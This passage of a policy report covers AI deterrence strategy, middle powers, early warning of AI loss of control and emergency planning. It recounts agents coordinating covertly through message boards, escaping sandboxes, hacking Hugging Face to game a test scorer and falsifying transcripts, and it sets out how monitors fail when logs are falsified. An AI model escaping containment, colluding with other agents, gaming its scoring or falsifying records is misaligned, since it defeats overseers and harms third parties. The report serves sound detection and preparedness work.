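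Inspections would help with that, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular, since a state needs inspections to know when its threat applies and needs the threat to get the inspections. The state could threaten something else, such as ordinary industry, but that would be blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state that refused all transparency as the pressure rose would reveal hostile intentions. But it might only be protecting its military secrets. A rival that treated every refusal as proof of guilt would repeat the mistake from the game, where a 31% suspicion was enough for an attack.

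Critics including Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt that anything short of nuclear weapons could stop an AI industry with hundreds of sites. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. AI chips are more scattered than those centrifuges were, several organisations run them, and operators could save many by cutting the power. Developers who notice tampering can restore an earlier copy of the model.

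The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues raise another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that obeys the threat gives up the same AI programme it would lose in an attack, so crossing the line is worth trying whenever there is any chance that the attack will fail. Hendrycks and Khoja would avoid this by aiming the threat at the riskiest methods, such as fully automated research, so that a state could obey and keep the rest of its programme. They add that even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. But the more of its programme a state can keep, the narrower the red line has to be, and Abecassis thinks nobody can monitor a narrow line.

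A third problem is speed. If automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, as some people think, the rival might not find out in time. Mazarr and his colleagues add that a state that built superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to prevent the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the process would take months to years according to most projections, and that they would set the red line earlier if those projections turned out to be wrong.

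Abecassis would have the threat apply much earlier, when a state starts making advanced chips or building very large data centres. Satellites can detect a data centre, and building one takes far longer than improving a model. But the threat would then hold back all advanced AI, including any benefits for medicine. Rehman's objection would also apply again, because a state that obeyed would be giving up nearly everything.

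Escalation is the objection with the worst consequences. Abecassis distinguishes threats to make an act fail, which tend to be more stable, from threats to punish it afterwards. But if sabotage only delays a project, a state must threaten punishment, and with it a wider war, to be taken seriously. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in their sabotage scenario, which fits this argument. Mazarr and his colleagues foresee a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's progress with near paranoia. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM can work only if the important people on both sides already believe in it. In any large government, some of those people may not have heard of it.

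Hendrycks and Khoja answer that much of this danger comes from superintelligence itself. States would have the same fears and the same poor information without MAIM, and an agreed escalation ladder at least gives them ways to signal before they fight. A weaker power such as Russia might go straight to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. This is a good reply to people who would rather race, but not to those who want a treaty or think governments could simply promise not to attack.

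Even if MAIM succeeds, *Against racing to AGI* predicts that it will be temporary, because better chips and methods will keep making dangerous projects easier. A long standoff could also make AI less safe, since each state would want systems that strongly favour its own side and monitor the other. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only for some years of stability, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

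It is unclear whether governments see things this way. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states have the foresight to act against a rival's AI so early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, and need no theory of superintelligence to begin. Abecassis asked in 2025 why the two powers had not already gone beyond export controls to threats or sabotage. Perhaps they don't yet believe the prize is as large as MAIM assumes.

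### Mazarr's mutual restraint

Mazarr thinks they are right not to believe it, since he expects progress to be gradual and uneven. In the game, suppose the leader gains 10 by crossing the line and the rival loses 15. If the rival would lose 20 by attacking, an attack is never worth making, even if it is certain to work, so the two states are safe from each other without threats.

He calls his strategy Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements: the promise not to attack; enough resilience to make an attack pointless, which he considers the most important; better intelligence on foreign AI programmes and on signs of misuse or loss of control; and enough investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.

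Mazarr also thinks that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate, which left neither with much to gain from striking first. MAIM makes a first strike part of the system. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics shouldn't judge MAIM by the rules of nuclear deterrence, because it never relied on retaliation. That answers the comparison but doesn't remove the incentive to strike first.

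Some evidence supports Mazarr's view of the dangers. He reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, he wrote that serious incidents of misuse or loss of control might begin within months. He expected such incidents, more than a sudden shift of power between states, to be the main danger.

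The elements of his strategy don't fit together perfectly, though. He wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding and dispersing its own. If China did the same, each would know less about the other. And if both countries invest enough to be sure they don't fall behind, they are still racing. The strategy might prevent a war but, apart from the alignment work he includes under resilience, do little to slow down a misaligned AI.

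Mazarr's plan still counts as planning without coordinated governance, because a promise not to attack doesn't limit what anyone may develop and needs no inspectors. The United States could make that promise, and improve its intelligence, investment and resilience, on its own. But the promise helps only if the other side believes it, and Mazarr would also like the two countries to work together on shared dangers such as AI-designed biological weapons. That takes more trust than spying does, and about as much as the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on.

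Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs less cooperation at the start than it does later. Hendrycks and Khoja say that its minimal forms require no treaty, but that the more stable ones include verification and enforcement. If both countries accepted those, MAIM would become coordinated governance. Until then, a government has to choose between MAIM and promising never to attack a rival's data centres, because it can't credibly make that promise while threatening to attack them.

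### What countries without a frontier developer can do

People usually call these countries middle powers, although *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars have never agreed on a definition. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes poor prospects for them. It predicts that an uncoordinated race will end in one of the three ways that Amadori's filters describe. Middle powers are unlikely to win such a race and can't stop it individually.

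A few states supply something that the superpowers need. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of the chips, and South Korea supplies much of the memory. Any of them could delay an AI programme by refusing to sell. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, agrees that this leverage is real but calls using it economically suicidal. The leverage also would not last, because a superpower that loses its supplier will start building its own factories and may have them within a few years. An embargo does not affect chips that are already running. It would slow a programme most if superintelligence needed far more computing power than exists today, and hardly at all if it needed only better software.

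States could share the burden by acting together. ControlAI, where Amadori works, and the AI safety company Conjecture have proposed a binding agreement among middle powers to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Members would stop selling AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. If an outsider crossed a series of red lines in AI research, members would raise the penalties together, from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for a fifth of the world's economic output and a fifth of its population, a threshold the European Union and India together would roughly meet. As more countries joined, staying out would do a country more harm, until even a superpower might prefer to be a member.

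Leicht respects the proposal's honesty about what it would take, but thinks no government would agree to it. He says it has "no off-ramps" and that members could gain a lot by defecting. For example, if the Netherlands stopped selling chip machines to the United States, Washington could offer another member excellent terms to defect. He also thinks that campaigns like this one make American politicians more hostile to any treaty. By its own account, the plan has to start early, since a superpower that believed total victory was close might tolerate complete isolation for a year or two. Even so, it is one of the few plans that give middle powers an active role, and countries could adopt the weaker penalties without committing to the strongest.

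Leicht would rather have middle powers look after their own interests. They could pay for defences against AI misuse and prepare for a world in which money and power flow from their workers to American AI companies, which they can't tax as Washington can. He doubts that European law will restrain those companies once it becomes a real burden to them, and the Commission's caution so far is some evidence for his view.

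States can also become less dependent by building data centres at home. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, which would let a country influence, develop and use AI in line with its own interests. A government with its own data centres and an open-weight model could keep its hospitals and ministries working if a foreign supplier cut it off. It would still need imported chips, and the model might be well behind the best. The research organisation Forethought recommends that middle powers secure access to American models and build the things that powerful AI needs, such as factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors. It doesn't recommend that they try to build frontier AI, because catching up with the United States looks too hard.

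How much bargaining power this gives them depends on what AI turns out to be good for. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht points out that if AI is mainly useful in war, great powers can keep it largely to themselves. If its value is mainly economic, they have more reason to share it, since foreign customers would help pay for it.

Some countries try to stay on good terms with both superpowers. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India, which delay commitments, align with different powers on different questions, and act as go-betweens when rules conflict. This approach can win a country influence over international standards and keep its options open. It becomes harder if the superpowers insist that everyone choose, and it gives no protection against an AI that escapes its developers' control.

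Other countries may commit to a patron. Chatham House describes states that fully join one superpower's AI ecosystem in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the extreme version a "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war, and then respects its ally's independence when nothing forces it to. If each condition had a 60% chance of being met once the earlier ones were, the wager would succeed about 13% of the time. It may still be better than the alternatives for a small country that already depends on American or Chinese protection.

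Nuclear weapons give a few middle powers another form of leverage, and Forethought advises these countries to keep the ability to strike back after an attack. The weapons are a poor tool for stopping AI research, because a threat of nuclear war over one more training run would be hard to believe. They might deter outright conquest, unless superintelligence found a way to disable them.

For that case, Forethought wants middle powers to bargain for superintelligence that would refuse orders from its owners to crush them. It also mentions putting American data centres where others could easily attack them, such as in space, which would give weaker countries a limited ability to take part in MAIM. The United States would have to accept such terms while it still needed something from its allies. Those allies would also need access to the training process to check that the AI would refuse, and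 no frontier developer has offered foreign governments such access.

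## Detecting dangerous AI behaviour early

A government that wants to stop an AI catastrophe has to see early what AI systems are doing, whoever built them. Intelligence agencies faced a similar problem in the Cold War, when they needed to know that an attack was coming. They call their method indications and warning. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, applies this method to AI.

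### How indications and warning works

Most dangerous events need preparation. An army about to invade has to move fuel and recall soldiers from leave, and both are easier to observe than a general's intentions. Analysts list the steps that must come before the event, choose a visible sign of each, assign someone to watch for it, and agree in advance which signs should raise the alarm.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish indicators, behaviours that would be worrying if they occurred, from indications, evidence that they have occurred. They propose seven indicators of loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, gradual drift away from safe behaviour, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that only looked right in training. For example, researchers trained an agent on a video game in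 which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept running to the right.

For an escape incident, a government might assign the watching like this:

| What has to happen first | Visible sign | Who could watch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents look for a way around their limits | Repeated blocked connections, or tools used for odd purposes | The developer's security team |
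| Agents gain access that nobody gave them | Accounts or permissions that no employee requested | The security team, and evaluators who can see the logs |
| Agents share what they learn | Messages between agents that should be isolated | Staff and evaluators who read the agents' transcripts |
| Agents reach the outside world | Traffic to places the task doesn't require | The developer, and cloud and network operators |
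| Agents misuse other people's systems | Customer accounts behaving strangely, or data leaving | The companies that own those systems |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also set warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, worrying behaviour appears only in research. At Level 2, isolated incidents occur in real use. At Level 3, the incidents form a pattern, or two indicators appear together. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, the controls have failed and people can't repair them.

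These levels are harder to apply than they look. On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed that summer's incidents at Level 2. But it also found three indicators in a single British case, which meets one of the criteria for Level 4. The scale does not specify whether an incident must meet one criterion or all of them, so two careful analysts could disagree by two levels about the same event. A government would need to settle that beforehand and attach an action to each level, because a warning is easy to ignore if it doesn't commit anyone to act.

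### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI traces the events back to May. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task, which depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet and failed. Four days later, another agent with a similar problem left a note in a shared store of software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet using information from the board. Around then, a team inside OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

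On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the store to communicate, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the store. Responders then discovered how much control the agents had, took the store offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered.

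METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on new ExploitGym tests, and on the evening of 8 July one of them started another message board. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets can't be broken in the way the test requires. The agents' goal was to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway.

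The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR found that stealing the answers, which early accounts assumed was the goal, was a weaker motive, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no proper solution. About 700 agents joined the attack. Their reasoning shows that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. By 13 July, when METR's evidence ends, they had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

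OpenAI says the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several parts. They also downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, relying heavily on its own AI defences, and disclosed it on 16 July. It had trouble analysing the attack because American models' safeguards blocked the work, so it used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.2, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*.

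On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attackers had taken any of OpenAI's data. It learned of its own role only because of an alert on 19 July about other unexpected activity in its systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

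### What a warning system would have had to see

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, but people at OpenAI had noticed the behaviour behind it about six weeks before the attack began. Two more warnings followed on 27 June and 5 July, 14 and 6 days before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or didn't act on.

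A person assigned to combine the existing observations would probably have helped more than extra sensors. Each observation had a fairly innocent explanation. Agents taking a hacking test are expected to probe computers, and servers crash for many reasons. But someone with all three reports would have seen agents in separate runs, weeks apart, trying to escape and sharing what they learned.

That person would have had to examine the model's training as well as the broken software. By 7 July OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, but research agents started a new board the next day. Their model had been trained while the earlier board and the forbidden internet access were available, which may have taught it that looking for other agents helps. If so, repairing the store could not have removed the habit, and a useful rule would be to raise the alert level whenever the same behaviour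 returns after a fix.

These signs are easier to spot in hindsight, as OpenAI also notes. Other cases from 2026 took even longer to come to light. After the news about Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic disclosed them at the end of July. In one run, Claude noted in its reasoning that its plan would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, then concluded that the setting was staged and went ahead. A monitor reading that reasoning as it appeared could have stopped the run.

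The British case went better. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 17 unsanctioned actions in its own cyber tests, 15 of them by a Claude Mythos 5 agent. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project by using fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer spotted the attempt, refused, and raised the alarm, as Hugging Face had when it was the target.

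The Institute for Security and Technology found the same three conditions in all of these incidents: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some route to the internet. An inspector can check for all three before a test begins, which gives earlier warning than watching for misbehaviour during the test.

### Where a government can get its information

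In these cases, the developer held almost all the early evidence. A government can require the developer to hand it over, but existing laws require little disclosure. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

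Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. California, New York and Illinois require reports of critical safety incidents and define them identically, using four categories. Three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce the behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A state would often need the facts that a report is supposed to provide before it could decide whether an event qualified. California's official also gave his view 16 days before METR revealed that agents had tampered with the records of their actions. Even that tampering might not have met the definition, since the agents were trying to fool a scorer and not OpenAI's staff.

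Amendments weakened the law before it passed. The California State Assembly (2025) lists changes that limited some categories to incidents causing actual harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI now wants California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But even a perfectly worded reporting duty with SB 53's 15-day deadline could not have stopped an attack that lasted three days, and could only have helped prevent later ones.

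California also requires large developers to summarise for the state, normally every three months, any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This duty, set out in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, is valuable because it can cover models the public never sees. But a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise, and Arnold and Llerena warn that such reporting duties reward companies for looking less carefully unless the law also sets a minimum standard for the assessments.

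The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. EU officials nonetheless learned of some of the 2026 cases from the press, and the Act may not cover a model that a company tests only in the United States. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets the Commission share what it learns with foreign governments that sign confidentiality agreements, so the US government could still be warned about an incident reported in the EU.

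Outside evaluators can find things that a company has missed or would rather not discuss, but only if the company gives them access. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research colleague spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed to study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May, and not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or response. METR admits that the risk of companies no longer inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally using independent researchers.

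Cloud and network operators can notice what a developer has overlooked, because an escaped agent needs somewhere to run and store its files. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a computer rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and a user's account at another company that OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI found no sign of damage to either company's own systems. To the operators, the agents may have looked like ordinary customers with unusual habits. Operators also can't see what happens inside a developer's network, where the first two months of this attack took place. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to notice the attack because it is an AI company that uses AI to defend itself, and a hospital or town hall might have missed it.

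Whistleblowers could have told the government about the message board in May. SB 53 protects employees who come forward, but the amendments removed protection for contractors, who may do some of the testing. Employees also need to recognise a problem before they can report it. OpenAI's staff had most of the information, but few people saw enough of it to do so. Developers could also give agents a way to report problems. Comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong post of METR's findings, quote a passage about an agent that judged the plan malicious and refused to take part. An agent like that could be a useful informant, although a misaligned one could use the same channel to mislead staff.

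### Why most alarms will be false

If all these sources worked, a government would face the opposite problem of having too many warnings. Suppose they produce 10,000 suspicious events a year, of which one is the start of a real loss of control. A detector catches 95% of real events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms (1% of 9,999) and catch the real event with a probability of 0.95. So the chance that a given alarm is real is:

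0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 99.99) = 0.94%

Someone who shut down a data centre after every alarm would be wrong more than 99 times out of 100, and people would soon stop listening. A second check that is just as accurate, and makes its mistakes independently, changes the picture. Only 1% of the false alarms get past it, which leaves about one a year:

0.9025 ÷ (0.9025 + 0.9999) = 47%

| Checks that must agree | Real events caught | False alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
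|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95% | 100 | 0.9% |
| Two | 90% | 1 | 47% |
| Three | 86% | 0.01 | 99% |

With each extra check, a developer also misses more real events. The best compromise is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. After one alarm, the developer can pause the affected agents and look at what they were doing. If each of the 100 false alarms takes 30 minutes, the time OpenAI now gives its staff to rule one out, the total is 50 hours a year. More disruptive measures can wait for the second check, as long as it takes minutes, not days.

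Anthropic found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, which is not far from the assumed rate of one real event in 10,000. At Anthropic's rate, a single alarm from the same detectors would have a 0.4% chance of being real, and two agreeing checks would raise that to 28%. The true rate could be higher, because Anthropic may have missed some bad runs.

### When the checks are not independent

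The 47% figure holds only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but harmless events can easily set off both. An authorised hacking test, for example, looks like an attack both to a network monitor and to an AI model reading the transcript. If half of the first check's false alarms also set off the second, about 50 false alarms remain, and the chance that an alarm is real falls from 47% to under 2%. Sharing the schedule of planned tests with the people who handle alarms would let them rule out many of these false alarms with little effort.

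An AI that hides its behaviour causes a worse problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it falsifies a log that both checks rely on. Together, the checks would then catch only 72% of real events instead of 90%. The chance that an alarm is real would barely change, falling from 47% to 42%, so the people running the system would have no reason to think they were missing more events.

This is a realistic worry after July. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it studied, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. All the examples it found were small and obvious experiments, but it can't rule out subtler ones. The agents left their written reasoning alone, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. That reasoning is therefore a helpful second source for now, but it may not stay one, since Tkeshelashvili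 and colleagues cite research in which models' written reasoning omitted what had influenced their answers.

METR's own investigation had a related weakness. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under a misleading description. METR found no evidence that the model had lied, but was not confident that investigators would have noticed if it had.

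A developer can make the checks more independent by having another company's model read the transcripts and by keeping network records on machines that the agents can't reach. People can also read a random sample. With falsified passages in 7% of transcripts, a sample of 30 would have had roughly a 90% chance of including at least one, though the reader would still have had to spot it. If only one agent in 10,000 were dangerous, a sample of that size would have a 0.3% chance of including its transcript, so investigators would need evidence from outside the developer's systems. When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared credentials on 20 July, each had its own record of the theft, so an agent that falsified every log at OpenAI would not have changed Hugging Face's record.

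## Writing and rehearsing a national emergency plan

OpenAI's on-call staff advised continuing the hacking test after the 27 June alert, and better sensors would not have changed that advice. An emergency plan settles such decisions in advance, so less depends on who is on duty.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to AI emergencies. It draws on counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where people prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), a RAND report, found that governments still had no common framework for a loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. It also warns that firewalls and malware detection may not contain an AI that is out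 of control, and that containment may fail if the AI gains significant resources before anyone notices. Officials may therefore have no time to invent procedures during the incident.

### What a plan has to settle

Without a threshold, officials argue about whether they are in an emergency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening in exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the government, for cyberattacks. The officials spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding to it.

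Somebody then has to declare the emergency. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this as more an institutional problem than a technical one. A plan could name one official and two deputies, so that someone is always available, and let whoever is on hand declare a provisional emergency that ministers must confirm within 24 hours.

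The declaration needs legal powers behind it. Officials may have to order a developer to stop a model, or a cloud company to freeze a customer's account and preserve its contents. British ministers could try the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary emergency regulations that Parliament must approve within days. Powers that nobody has prepared in advance tend to be too weak or too broad. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which some participants thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage and wanted an aggressive response that would have bypassed the US government's usual processes. Giving emergency powers an expiry date and requiring reports to the legislature would make it harder for a leader to use an AI emergency to seize lasting power.

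Governments and developers need to be able to reach each other at night and at weekends. Somani and colleagues want developers to write escalation procedures and train staff to use them, and want governments to consider mandatory incident reporting. In the European exercises, the government knew only what FlowGPT's developer chose to share. The government had also funded the company, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and procurement to obtain more information. A government could do this by requiring disclosure in its contracts before a crisis.

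The public will need instructions when phones, websites and video may all be unreliable. A government could agree on a few radio frequencies in advance and give hospitals, water companies and broadcasters a way to check that a message is genuine without going online. Participants in the European exercises found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than a general warning or silence. For example, a government could tell water companies to disconnect a particular brand of pump controller.

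An escaped agent may be using servers that foreign governments control. Chatham House recommends drafting commitments beforehand that states can adopt quickly in a crisis, and using existing channels between technical experts. It cites the WannaCry ransomware, which spread around the world in 2017, as a case where such channels proved useful. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on could help if engineers on both sides are allowed to use it.

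### Three scales for the same incident

A severity scale tells everyone which part of the plan applies. Three existing scales measure different things.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, rank loss of control by severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A *Deviation* causes some harm, but less than the economic threshold the US government uses to identify national-level events in its Strategic National Risk Assessment. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

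Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, starts from the response. His framework covers only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Its three levels are successive questions, not degrees of severity:

1. Can people regain control at all? If not, only resilience built beforehand can help.
2. If they can, is the AI deliberately working against them (adversarial), or did control slip away through the way systems interact (accidental)?
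3. Which measures fit? Accidental cases call for circuit breakers, which trip automatically and reset easily, like a halt in stock trading. Adversarial cases call for escalating steps, each of which needs higher authorisation and stays in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

A separate set of classes describes severity. Class 0 needs measures no wider than a single facility, Class 1 justifies significant restrictions on infrastructure such as networks and data centres, and Class 2 justifies shutting down critical infrastructure across a wide area.

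US agencies grade cyber incidents from 0 (baseline) to 5 (emergency) by their likely effect on public safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties and public confidence. An incident at level 3 or above counts as significant and calls for a coordinated federal response.

The table applies all three to the Hugging Face attack and to a worse version in which the agents also copy a highly capable model's weights to servers abroad but have not yet used them to do any damage. The gradings are unofficial judgements.

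| Scale | Hugging Face attack | Same attack, with weights copied abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Deviation | Still a Deviation by damage so far; Bounded if analysts count the damage likely to follow |
| Gruetzemacher | Too mild to count as loss of control; Class 0 measures are enough | Adversarial, probably Class 1 |
| US cyber scale | Level 2 or 3, depending on its effect on public confidence | Probably Level 4, because of the threat to national security |

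Gruetzemacher's scale would leave the real attack to the companies, while a Level 3 rating would bring in several federal agencies. In the worse version, a government that waited for economic damage would miss the best time to act. Gruetzemacher calls this time the "self-exfiltration window", when a capable AI has become independent but still relies on a few computers that people can identify.

His distinction between accidental and adversarial cases is also hard to apply to the July attack. The agents knowingly broke rules, which looks adversarial, but they did so to get a better test score and became dangerous largely by coordinating with one another, which looks accidental. The distinction matters because a circuit breaker works only if cutting the connection stops the problem, and OpenAI's agents responded by starting a new message board. A cautious plan would treat an incident as adversarial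 as soon as the behaviour returns after a fix.

A national plan could avoid some of these disputes by grading each incident twice, once for the harm so far and once for how soon it will become much harder to stop. The higher grade would determine who has to be woken up.

### The Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND tested how American officials might handle a much worse emergency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises held over two months starting in spring 2025. Each lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Participants played the cabinet-level officials who advise the President on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

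The four exercises had 50 places. Current or former government officials filled 17, including seven who had served at a senior level, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. Nine of the 12 people in the third exercise were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth came from government.

In the first turn, participants learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They didn't communicate, and their motives were unknown.

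In the first turn, participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. A country can't easily mobilise against China while asking it for help, so acting on a wrong guess could have ruined their chance to respond correctly.

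Participants found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame. They wanted to strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Fear of further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive and disruptive action.

Participants then found that they lacked prepared options. In every exercise, they doubted that the United States could shut down internet-connected machines on a large scale. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, and many would be imports, so the government would need help from foreign manufacturers. Their best guide to what infrastructure to unplug first was the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also couldn't tell how much harm the shutdowns themselves would do.

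In the second turn, participants wanted to attack the rogue AI but had no tested way to do so. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four groups wanted a back channel to China. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications, so even calling allies and companies would require a separate system. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy suspect machines. Some thought the scale of the threat might justify it, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed.

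### What the exercises cannot show

The exercises are good evidence of what experienced people would ask for but weak evidence of what would work, because the script made the scenario worse in the second turn whatever participants decided in the first. RAND also withheld the attacker's identity, so participants unsurprisingly wanted to know it, but the conflict between their preferred responses is still informative.

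RAND picked participants partly for their knowledge of AI or interest in it, and a real cabinet might know less. The organisers also changed the scenario slightly between exercises. A two-hour exercise can't reproduce the strain of a week without sleep. Smith and colleagues note that their list of capabilities is not exhaustive. They plan to run the scenario again, giving participants either ready-made plans to criticise or a working ability to identify the attacker. Comparing those runs with the first four would give better evidence of which preparations change decisions.

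Rehearsing a different scenario also produces different requests. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists enhanced biological surveillance among the capabilities that would help in its exercise. A government that rehearsed only the robot attack might never think to ask for it.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They take four kinds of threat (loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attack and AI-assisted cyberattack) and look for eight varied scenarios of each. They then rate whether each government capability would be usable, necessary and effective in each scenario, and whether it would harm anyone else.

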